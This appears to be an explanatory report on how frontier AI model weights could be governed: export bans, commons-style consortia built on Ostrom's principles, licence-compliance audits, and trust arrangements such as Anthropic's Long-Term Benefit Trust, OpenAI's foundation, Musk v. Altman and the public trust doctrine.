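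A ban would work better on large models than on small ones. Few people own the chips that K3 needs, so rules for cloud companies could stop many casual users from running it. But an organised criminal group could afford to rent the chips, and some providers operate outside American jurisdiction. The rules would have almost no effect on a small model that runs on one good computer. A ban would also do little about copies already downloaded, so it has to come before the weights are public.

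American export law was not designed to restrict models that foreign companies have already published. *The open weight paradox*, a forum post, recounts that the January 2025 US export rule on model weights exempted published ones, and that the government dropped the whole rule that May. Khawam argues that export controls can still help, but only at points that governments can control. For Chinese models, the most effective point is the developer's decision to publish, which Beijing can control. Amodei thinks China might agree to limits on models that help make biological weapons, because such weapons would harm China too.

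## Setting up weights as a commons

A group could share a frontier model among its members without opening it to everyone. Farmers, fishers and foresters have managed shared resources this way for centuries, and several proposals for AI borrow their methods. How well those methods suit model weights depends mostly on how much control the group has over copies.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's answer

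The best-known argument against sharing comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin, who imagined a pasture open to anyone in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Suppose one more cow brings its owner $100 and does $300 of damage to the grass, which ten herders share equally. The owner gains $100 and loses $30, so the cow is worth adding. If all ten herders add a cow, each gains $100 and loses $300. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons "brings ruin to all", and he recommended private property for land and coercive laws or taxes for pollution.

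Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for this work, answered Hardin with evidence that many fishing villages, irrigation districts and forest communities had written their own rules. Some of their systems had lasted for centuries. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) find four mistakes in Hardin's story. He described a pasture without rules rather than a shared one with rules. He assumed that the herders hardly talk to each other and that they think only of immediate gain, and he saw no remedies except private ownership and government control. Hardin later narrowed his claim. His encyclopedia entry for Econlib, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, predicts ruin for an "unmanaged commons".

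In laboratory experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues, people who shared a resource anonymously and could not communicate took too much from it, as Hardin expected, but those who could talk face to face did not.

People who download an open model such as Kimi K3 resemble the anonymous group, since most will never know who the others are. Open access does much less harm here than on a pasture, because copying the weights doesn't use them up.

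Hardin's less famous example, pollution, fits open weights better than his overgrazed pasture does. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river bears only a small part of the damage. Someone who strips a model's safeguards to run scams likewise keeps the profit while other people bear the loss, and downloaders have no group that could stop it.

### What can run out when copying is free

*Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* distinguishes an idea from the artifact that records it, such as a book, and the facility that stores the artifact, such as a library. Facilities deteriorate if nobody pays for their upkeep. A weight file is an artifact, while the servers, test suites and staff that make it useful are closer to a facility and sometimes run short.

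Running a large model takes chips every day. Elkins (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, notes that research funders sometimes pay for training but offer comparatively little for running models afterwards. Feedback on open models is also harder to use because complaints stay scattered among the companies that host them, whereas the developer of a closed service can learn from complaints about its bad answers.

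Garrido-Merchán explains that a benchmark, a set of test questions for evaluating models, also loses its value once developers train models on those questions. Somebody then has to write new ones. Software libraries need upkeep too, because they stop working if nobody updates them as other software changes.

Many open-weight models have little documentation about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, a page describing the model, but only 376 included fields dedicated to safety. Many of those contained little more than a warning that the model might produce harmful content. A model's popularity had almost no relation to how thoroughly its developer documented it.

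When labels are unreliable, every user has to check a model's origins again. The Books3 data set contained 196,640 books from a pirate library, yet it circulated under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Developers who relied on the label took on a legal risk they could not see.

### Ostrom's eight principles applied to a shared model

Ostrom found no specific rules that successful groups had in common, so she looked for more general regularities and published eight principles in 1990. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) explains them and describes a student's review of 33 later studies, of which 24 moderately or strongly supported the principles and one strongly contradicted them. The original cases were mostly small groups of similar people, and Hess and Ostrom leave open whether the principles hold for something as large as a knowledge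 commons. The principles are a good checklist for a model-sharing group but don't guarantee that it will last.

A commons first needs clear boundaries, so that members know what they share and who belongs. For a model, they would have to decide whether they share only the original file or also fine-tuned versions and models distilled from the model's answers. They must also be able to keep others out. Declaring a boundary does little by itself. In one farming community next to Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, almost 80 percent of the farmers surveyed knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. A group can keep others out while the weights stay on machines it controls, but not after the file becomes public.

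Members' benefits should also be in proportion to what they contribute. A model-sharing group could follow this principle fairly easily, since the operator of a chip can measure how long each member uses it. A hospital that pays for 5 percent of the computing could have 5 percent of the running time. Open download removes the link between contribution and benefit, because a hosting company can earn money from a model without helping to pay for the next one. Moonshot tries to restore part of that link by requiring a separate agreement with large hosts.

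Most people affected by the rules should help change them. Members could vote on safeguards, new training runs and whether to publish the weights. But a fishery's rules mainly affect the people who fish there, while a model's safeguards also protect people outside the group from fraud and cyberattacks. Twenty companies could vote for weaker safeguards to save money, and only outsiders would bear the loss. The group would therefore need to include outsiders with real votes, or be bound by a law that sets a minimum standard.

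Somebody has to monitor members, and in Ostrom's cases the monitors were users or answered to them. A study of 130 forests in a dozen countries found that local people with harvesting rights were more likely to monitor each other, and that forests were in better condition where they did. Monitors of a shared model would need a record of every login, copy and change to the safeguards. Shared servers can keep such a record, but nobody can keep one for a file on a stranger's computer. Monitoring also reduces privacy, and many organisations choose open weights so that no one else sees their data. The group could record who copies or modifies the weights and let members keep their queries private, but it would then detect theft more reliably than misuse.

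Ostrom found that penalties should start small and increase. This puzzled her, because economists recommend penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from an offence. She came to see the first small penalty mainly as a way to show the offender that others noticed, and everyone else that somebody is checking. A model-sharing group could warn a member that used too much computing or handled passwords carelessly, then cut its allowance, then expel it. Gradual penalties do not suit a leak, though, because a member that publishes the weights does all the damage at once, and an expelled member that kept a copy loses only access to the next version.

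Groups need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Members could name an arbitrator in their contract to decide, for example, who controls a version that one of them has fine-tuned. Companies do this routinely, and this is probably the easiest principle to meet.

Governments must at least tolerate the group's right to make its own rules. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* describes how fishing unions on the American coast tried to limit entry and catches in the 1950s. The Justice Department prosecuted them, and the courts found that they had broken antitrust law. AI companies that pooled a model, kept others out and agreed on its price could be prosecuted too. An export order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 could also cut off a group's foreign members overnight. The group can't remove these risks by itself, but a legislature could exempt it from some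 antitrust and export rules in return for open admission and security standards.

Large systems work best when they are governed in layers. Irrigation districts often have one set of rules for dividing water among the main channels and another for sharing it among the farmers along each one. Similarly, a central body could hold the base model and set the security rules, while a group of hospitals governed a medical version. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, in which national centres operate within a Union-level body.

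Boundaries, monitoring and sanctions all require control over copies, so a group that lets anyone download its model can apply them only to the people who build the model, not to those who use it. Wikipedia, for example, lets anyone copy its articles, but its volunteers decide which edits stay, watch for vandalism and block repeat offenders. An open-weight project can be a commons in the same sense, but this is enough only if the copies are harmless.

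### Three designs compared

Three ways of sharing weights combine these principles differently. A company can publish the weights under a licence, as Moonshot did with K3. Many contributors can build a model together and then release it, as the BigScience collaboration did in 2022 with BLOOM, a multilingual language model. Or a consortium can share the weights only among its members, under common security rules.

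| Principle | Free download with a licence | Shared production, then release | Members-only consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | None once the file is public | Around contributors, not copies | Around members and copies |
| Costs match benefits | Developer pays, everyone may gain | Contributors and funders pay, everyone may gain | Members pay in proportion to use |
| A say in the rules | Developer only | Contributors, until release | Members, and outsiders if the contract gives them votes |
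| Monitoring | Public uses only | The building of the model | All copying and changes at shared sites |
| Graduated sanctions | Mainly legal threats and lost business | Loss of standing in the project | From a warning to expulsion |
| Dispute settlement | Courts | The project's own procedures | Arbitration |
| Government recognition | Needed for release | Needed for release | Needed under antitrust and export law |
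| Layers | Independent versions, no common body | Possible during production | Central body with sector groups |

### Free download and the evidence on licences

A published licence could in principle set rules for people who never meet. Courts may not enforce it, but it might still work if later users copied its terms and followed them, though recent audits show that they seldom do.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains in which a data set went into a model and the model went into an application. Permissive licences, which allow nearly anything, survived the whole chain 95.1 percent of the time. Every category of licence that imposed real obligations survived less than 7 percent of the time. Licences written specifically for AI, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application. StarCoder,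 a model that writes computer code, has such a licence, and of the 321 applications built on it that declared any licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader audit by the same team, found that 35.5 percent of steps from model to application replaced restrictive licence terms with permissive ones.

These audits checked the licence labels on models and did not track how people used the models. A developer who drops a ban on surveillance from the label may never build a surveillance tool. The 2026 study also covers only models whose makers declared their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face, and compliance among the rest could be better or worse. Even so, someone who receives a model without its original terms can hardly follow them, which is reason enough not to rely on licences for safety.

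Chae and colleagues found acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses, for only 106 of the 500 models they studied. Most of the 500 had permissive licences, which grant broad rights to use a model for any purpose, so a separate policy against harmful uses may contradict the licence. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

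Free download also leaves users dependent on whoever makes the next model. In *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, compares them to tenants because a company can end its gift at any time. Stasenko overstates the point by suggesting that a company could withdraw the weights themselves, since nobody can recall a downloaded file, but a company can stop publishing new ones. If hacking ability keeps growing at the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated, an open model that matches the leading models today and has no successor for a year would then handle hacking tasks only about a sixth as long as the leading models could.

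This is less serious when there are several suppliers. If Moonshot stopped publishing, users could move to DeepSeek, Z.ai or another developer, so competition would provide some of the security of a commons. But most of the leading open developers are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict them all at once, which weakens that protection. A group that wants a secure supply needs to be able to build models, or at least pay someone who can.

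### BLOOM and open source AI

BigScience, an open scientific collaboration, trained the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM on a national supercomputer, using a public grant of computing time. It released the weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, and other researchers measured the model's life-cycle carbon emissions. Garrido-Merchán rates the project as strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring.

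That rating fits the building of BLOOM better than its use. Contributors could shape the model and its licence, but they had no more control over copies afterwards than Moonshot has over copies of K3. The computing grant paid for one model and gave the community no regular income for a successor. K3 has about sixteen times as many weights as BLOOM, so a similar project at today's frontier would need far more money. BLOOM shows that a large community can run a serious training project, but not that it can keep up with companies that train new models continually.

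A community that wants to continue someone else's work needs more than the weights. The Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative in 2024, requires three things, as Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, summarises it:

- the complete code for training and running the system
- the weights and other parameters
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

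The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself, partly because they often have no right to redistribute it. Some free-software groups object that nobody can properly study or modify a model without the original data. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has a top tier that includes the raw training data, intermediate versions of the model and training logs.

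In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026), James Landay, a computer scientist who directs the institute, argues that open weights let people run a model, while open source AI also lets them find out whether to trust it and build the next one. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". For a commons, being able to build the next model is the more important gain, because it reduces the harm if the original developer leaves.

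Hatta adds that even complete disclosure may not let anyone reproduce a model exactly, because the result also depends on random numbers, software versions and the type of chip. Exact reproduction matters to an auditor who wants to prove that published weights came from the stated data. A community that only wants a successor can accept a roughly equivalent model, but it still needs the chips to train it.

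A community also has to choose between releasing a model as open source, which gives everyone the same freedom to use it, and making rules about what people may do with it. The Open Source Initiative's standard for licences forbids discrimination against any field of activity, so an approved licence cannot prohibit weapons work or surveillance. BLOOM's licence restricts some uses and therefore fails that standard.

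### Why copyleft does not carry over to weights

Free-software licences such as the GNU General Public License have a share-alike condition known as copyleft. Stasenko wants an equivalent for AI that would keep modified models open and require companies that sell access to pay a share back to the commons.

Copyleft is hard to apply to weights because it depends on copyright, which probably does not cover them. Weights also have no single equivalent of source code, which a programmer can read, change and turn back into a program. Hatta instead lists the training code, the data, the settings, the order of random numbers, the software and the hardware, and each has different owners and legal limits. It is also unclear which later models would have to stay open. Fine-tuned copies are obvious candidates, but a rule might not cover a model distilled from the original model's outputs.

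Copyleft also worked partly because rewriting a large program took more work than obeying the licence, and AI has reduced that work. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains a Python library called chardet, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days and then replaced its copyleft licence with a permissive one. An analysis found less than 1.3 percent structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well to claim an independent rewrite, and no court has decided the question. Distillation offers a similar way around a copyleft licence for weights.

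Hatta suggests replacing copyleft with a requirement that outsiders be able to rebuild a model from its declared ingredients. This would help verify how developers made their models, but it wouldn't stop anyone from taking a model and giving nothing back. A contract among known members is a more promising way to prevent that.

### A contract among members

A consortium can give the weights only to people who have signed its contract, whereas a public licence reaches people who never saw it. Jewitt and colleagues recommend contracts or controlled access to rights holders who need real control. The contract could do several things that copyleft tries to do:

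- define fine-tuned and distilled versions as part of the shared resource
- require members to contribute improvements, money or computing time
- ban members from passing on the weights, and from continuing to use them after leaving
- set a payment for leaks in advance, backed by a deposit
- let members publish older models once testing shows that this is safe

With an agreed payment for leaks, the consortium would not have to prove how much a leak cost it. Courts generally enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss. The consortium could also keep trade secret protection, since its members would hold the weights in confidence.

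Funding is the harder problem. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a research commons that would give universities, companies and public funders shared access to frontier-scale computing. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and accepts that a commons will not match the largest laboratories' budgets. He does not say who could join or who would hold the weights. If twenty members split a $2 billion training run equally, each would pay $100 million, which rules out most universities and hospitals. Stasenko proposes selling access to the model and using the income for the next run, as an energy cooperative pays for new equipment from its members' bills. This might work for a model somewhat behind the frontier, but the first run would still need a large grant or loan.

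The consortium would also be a private owner to everyone outside it. If ten large companies shared a model and admitted nobody else, the result would look more like a cartel than a commons. The consortium could reduce this problem by publishing its admission criteria, charging larger members higher fees, and offering cheaper access to researchers who cannot afford to join.

More members bring in more money, but they also increase the risk of a leak if each keeps a copy of the weights. If each of *n* members has an independent chance *p* of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With twenty members and a made-up *p* of 2 percent, that is 33 percent a year. If the members instead use the model at three secure sites, each with the same 2 percent chance of a leak, the risk falls to about 6 percent. Real risks would not be independent, and a site serving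 twenty members might attract more attackers, but sharing a few secure sites still seems much safer than giving every member a copy.

Keeping few copies makes it easier for members to lose access to the weights. Hess and Ostrom observe that academic journals were robust when many libraries held printed copies, and became vulnerable when libraries only licensed access from a publisher. A single government order could shut down three sites in the same country. Placing the sites in different countries would protect members against that, but it would also subject the weights to several sets of export and security laws, and the consortium would have to decide which governments it trusts before training anything.

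## Placing weights under trustees

Members of a consortium can vote to change their own rules, so a group that guards its model well today could weaken the safeguards or sell the weights next year. A trust makes this harder because trustees must use their power over the model for somebody else's benefit or for a stated purpose, and a court can intervene if they don't.

In the AI debate, "trust" refers to quite different arrangements. At Anthropic, trustees choose most of the directors of the company that owns the weights. A charity owns part of OpenAI and appoints its board. Under the much older public trust doctrine, the state holds certain resources for the public and may not freely give them away.

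### The parts of a trust and the duties of trustees

To create a trust, a founder, called the settlor, writes the terms and hands legal control of property to trustees. The terms name either beneficiaries or a purpose, and somebody must be able to go to court if the trustees ignore the terms.

Suppose a company transfers its rights in a model to three trustees. It instructs them to license the model to hospitals, never to publish the weights, and to report every year to a medical association, which may sue them. The company can't change these terms afterwards unless it reserved the power to do so. Without that power, a later chief executive who wanted to publish the weights would have to persuade a judge to alter the trust. This permanence is the reason to use a trust, but it also means the company has to guess which terms will still be sensible in ten years.

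Trustees owe a duty of loyalty to act for the beneficiaries or the trust's purpose and not for themselves. Courts apply it strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of an English market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took it for himself, and the court made him hand it over to the child. A trustee of weights who invested in the cloud company hosting the model could expect similar treatment.

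Trustees owe a duty of care. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), a Massachusetts court held that trustees must manage money as prudent people manage their own, but are not liable for losses that prudence could not have prevented. Whether trustees breach this duty by publishing weights probably depends on whether they tested the model thoroughly first, not on whether a criminal later misuses it.

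Neither duty has much effect unless somebody can enforce it. The beneficiaries of a family trust can sue. A charity serves the public, so in the United States the state attorney general usually acts on the public's behalf. Delaware also allows trusts that serve a purpose without being charities, and their terms can name an enforcer. A vague purpose is harder to enforce, because a trustee can defend almost any decision about a model as good for humanity in the long run. A specific rule, such as a ban on publishing the weights before an outside laboratory has tested them, leaves much less room for dispute.

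### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose in its charter. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 the company added a Delaware trust with the same purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust has five seats and that the company tries to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in its success.

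The trustees hold a single share, called Class T. It pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. In 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director.

The trustees hold none of the five rights over the weights. Executives decide who may query Claude and which safeguards it has, the directors supervise the executives, and the trustees choose most of the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

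The right of Anthropic's trustees that bears most directly on the weights is advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reports that these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a power to block important decisions. The charter as loops describes it gives the trustees notice but no veto, so they would probably have to block a transfer through the directors they appointed.

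This makes it important that the trustees fill their seats on the board. In early October 2026 the trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since May. The vacancy left the trust without a majority, with three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. The charter let the chief executive, whom the trustees are supposed to oversee, break ties.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four in office in late October, with the fifth seat empty:

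- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security

Anthropic's trustees are distinguished, but none of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body and "not an AI safety body".

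### The 2026 prospectus and who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps its power to elect most directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders gets a second special share, Class F. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder business, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg puts the co-founders' ordinary holdings at about 240 million shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company in total, so their votes far exceed their financial stake.

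The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after enough founders leave. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

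Anthropic has always allowed sufficiently large majorities of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds when it set up the trust. Before the prospectus came out, loops found that the charter let shareholders convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trustees agreed, and inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees are to receive Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry votes only on limited matters.

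The arrangement seems to protect the mission better against outside investors than against insiders. An investor who bought every public share could not replace the trust's directors, but the founders and enough of their staff apparently could. Employees may well care about the mission more than investors do, but the people running a company under pressure from a rival may be tempted to loosen its safeguards, and the trustees would then need to be able to resist them.

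Very few people can take the matter to court. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Delaware law also lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its interests if they own 2 percent of the company or, once it is listed, stock worth $2 million. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, $2 million is about one millionth of Anthropic, so a moderately rich investor could bring that claim. Being harmed by a stolen model would not give a person the right to bring it.

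Such a claim would also be hard to win, since the law protects informed, disinterested directors unless no sensible person could have approved their decision. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, says that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, but that directors of a public benefit corporation can refuse such an offer. Since the weights go with the company, those directors can also refuse a buyer for the weights.

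### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it converted the business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent and Microsoft received 27 percent, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the restructuring in order to protect the charity's assets. They let it proceed on conditions, of which these bear most directly on the models:

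- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can order the company to reduce a risk, or to halt the release of a model.
- At least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board.

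The committee's power to halt a release is probably the closest that any body of this kind has come to a veto over a frontier model. It is more direct than any power Anthropic's trustees hold, because the committee can act on a particular model without first replacing a director. At the time of the restructuring, the two boards had almost the same members, so the foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves. The condition about separate directors addresses this weakness.

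The foundation's financial stake creates a subtler conflict. At the $852 billion valuation reported by The Next Web, that stake is worth about $220 billion. If halting a flagship model cut the share price by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $22 billion. Loyalty to the mission may still require the halt, but a director could honestly believe that the lost money would have done more good. Anthropic's trustees avoid this conflict because their share pays nothing. However, they also have no endowment for hiring experts, while the foundation could afford as many as it wanted.

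### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and by most accounts gave it $38 million, sued its leaders in 2024 for breach of charitable trust. He argued that they had accepted donations for a non-profit laboratory and used them to build a private fortune. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and started selling the Picassos. Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's restructuring, remove Sam Altman, and order payment of up to $134 billion to the non-profit.

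On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years, so the result depended on when that period began. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and that the for-profit had been public knowledge since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the caps on investors' profits in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this point because it depended on disputed facts.

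The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely.

The ruling left open the questions that matter to someone designing a trust. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) lists what the court would otherwise have had to decide, including whether the founders' messages to Musk created a charitable trust and whether the restructuring broke it. The court also did not settle whether a donor may bring such a case. The traditional rule leaves enforcement to the state, and California's attorney general had declined to join Musk. So the verdict can't support the claim that OpenAI kept its promises or that a laboratory may freely turn a charity into a business.

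Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Molo also planned an appeal. The court's docket would show whether one was filed. An appeal would be difficult because the judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings about who knew what and when. Even if Musk won the appeal, the remaining questions would probably have to go to trial.

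### The state as trustee

In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted the Illinois Central Railroad more than a thousand acres of land under Lake Michigan, along the Chicago waterfront. It repealed the grant four years later, and the US Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). The Court held that Illinois owned the lake bed "in trust for the people of the state", so that they could sail, trade and fish there without private interference. A legislature could grant small parcels for wharves, which help people use the water, but it could not give away control of a whole harbour.

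Courts have drawn three limits from such cases. The state must keep the resource available to the general public for a public purpose, may not sell it, and must maintain it for particular kinds of use. In effect, one legislature can't deprive later ones of the resource, so the doctrine appeals to people who worry about irreversible decisions.

Some American courts have extended the public trust doctrine from navigable rivers to the groundwater that feeds them, and India's Supreme Court has applied it to air, forests and whole ecosystems. Pennsylvania's constitution makes the state trustee of public natural resources for "generations yet to come".

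*The Public Trust in Data* (Huq, 2021) proposes extending the public trust doctrine to personal data. States and cities would hold the rights to their residents' personal and location data in trust. They could let companies use the data, and could even transfer some of it, if that benefited the public broadly and not just a few firms, and courts could enforce these limits. Huq would leave the files with private companies because a government that had both the rights and the files could use them to spy on its citizens.

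The same division could work for a model. A public trustee might decide whether anyone may publish or sell the weights, while the developer keeps the only copies. This would partly address Friedman's worry about a state that controls the means of dissent, though a trustee with power over safeguards could still influence what the model will discuss.

### A public trust over training data

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, would place the trust one step earlier, at the text that developers train on. They observe that one writer who withholds a blog post has no bargaining power, because a few documents make no difference to a model. A national trust that controlled most of the text could bargain for everyone. It would work in four steps:

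1. The trust collects training data from the internet, along with data that citizens entrust to it.
2. Commercial developers license the data and accept checks that they trained on nothing else.
3. Laws and incentives discourage them from collecting their own.
4. The trust negotiates the terms, including a share of the revenue for funds that support artists, writers and others who contribute to the commons.

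Canada already collects a similar levy on blank recording media for its musicians. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so a 1 percent royalty would have raised $168 million from that company alone.

Such a trust would not own any weights, but it could use its licences to influence how developers manage them. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring outside audits, and requiring developers to offer models through controlled services when open access would do more harm than good. A developer that broke the terms would lose its supply of data for the next model.

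The plan depends on its third step, which has become harder since 2023. Since the fair-use rulings of 2025, developers have had less reason to pay for a licence. Congress would have to restrict training on public text, and developers could respond by training abroad. Chan and colleagues also foresaw that models might increasingly learn from text written by other models. Distillation and reinforcement learning have since become central to frontier training, so a trust holding human text would control a smaller share of what developers need.

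### Could the doctrine reach weights made by private firms?

A court is very unlikely to declare that privately trained weights already belong to the public trust. Lakes, air and forests existed before anyone claimed them, and in the American cases the state began with title to the land or water. The public trust doctrine limits how a state may dispose of what it holds, but it doesn't turn goods that a company made at its own expense into public property.

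The best argument for extending the public trust doctrine to model weights draws on the groundwater cases. If courts protect groundwater because pumping it drains a public river, they might supervise models because models degrade the public store of knowledge, through machine-written papers and lost visits to websites. But a court would first have to accept that the store of knowledge is itself a trust resource. Even then, the usual remedy would be to limit the damage. The public would not gain ownership of the weights, just as its right in a river does not give it ownership of a boat that pollutes the water.

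A legislature that took over the weights by statute would probably have to pay for them, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property for this purpose. A secret frontier model would probably qualify, even if the developer's other rights in its weights are weak, and compensation could reach many billions of dollars.

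The doctrine's first limit, that a trustee must keep the resource available to the general public, might seem to require publishing the weights. That would be reckless for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A legislature could avoid this by defining public use as a right to query the model on fair terms.

The public trust doctrine suits publicly funded models much better than privately funded ones. If a government finances a model, the law that establishes the project could put the weights in public trust, so that a later government short of cash could not sell them to one company. The government could attach similar terms to large grants of public computing time. A private developer would then accept the trust in exchange for the grant, so the trust would not depend on treating weights as a natural resource like a lake.

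### A checklist for drafting the trust

Whoever sets up the trust has to decide first what the trustees will hold, because the other terms depend on it.

| Trustees hold | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the company | Choose and remove directors | Act slowly, and only through other people |
| A veto on release or transfer | Stop one particular act | Need to hear of it in time, and cannot start anything |
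| The rights in the weights | License the model and withdraw the licence | Need money, staff and good security |

For a company's frontier model, a veto seems the most useful of these. It covers irreversible decisions and leaves daily operation to people who understand the system. Giving the trustees votes as well would help, since directors who ignored them would risk their seats. Having trustees hold the rights makes more sense for a model that a consortium or a government has paid for. Even then, a company that runs the model keeps a working copy, so trustees who withdraw its licence may need a court to make it stop.

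The terms should also name who may sue. An attorney general is a good choice but has many other duties and may not want to fight a large local employer. A second enforcer, such as a university or a consumer body with a budget for lawyers, would reduce that risk. *Musk v. Altman* shows why the company should also have to notify the enforcers formally of every major change to its structure or safeguards. Formal notice would prevent arguments years later about when the time limit for suing began.

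Trustees can't use their powers over things they don't know about, so they need test results, incident reports and notice of planned releases early enough to hire their own experts. A fixed notice period, such as 30 days, is better than "reasonable notice", which a fast-moving developer such as Moonshot might take to mean a few days. The developer's staff should be able to contact the trustees without going through management.

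Formal power may still not be enough to make trustees' decisions last. OpenAI's non-profit directors had the power to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and did so, but he was back within days after employees and investors took his side. Trustees who may have to make an unpopular decision should agree beforehand on how they will explain it and who can run the company if its executives leave.

Removal rules have to guard against idle or captured trustees without letting the company dismiss those who oppose it. A court could remove a trustee for a breach of duty, and outside bodies could nominate some of the replacements. Anthropic's one-year terms may be too short, because a trustee who expects to need colleagues' votes each year has a reason to avoid quarrels. The empty seat on Anthropic's board suggests also having someone else fill any position that trustees leave vacant for, say, 90 days.

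The terms also have to cover what happens if the trust runs short of money. Albert Barnes, an American collector, left his paintings in a trust that required them to stay exactly where he had hung them, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. His foundation ran short of funds, and in 2004 a judge allowed it to move the collection into the city despite his instructions. A trust for weights would face the same danger sooner, because running a model costs far more than displaying paintings. At the price Hyperstack paid for its older chips, running Kimi K3 for a year would cost about $560,000, not counting security or staff.

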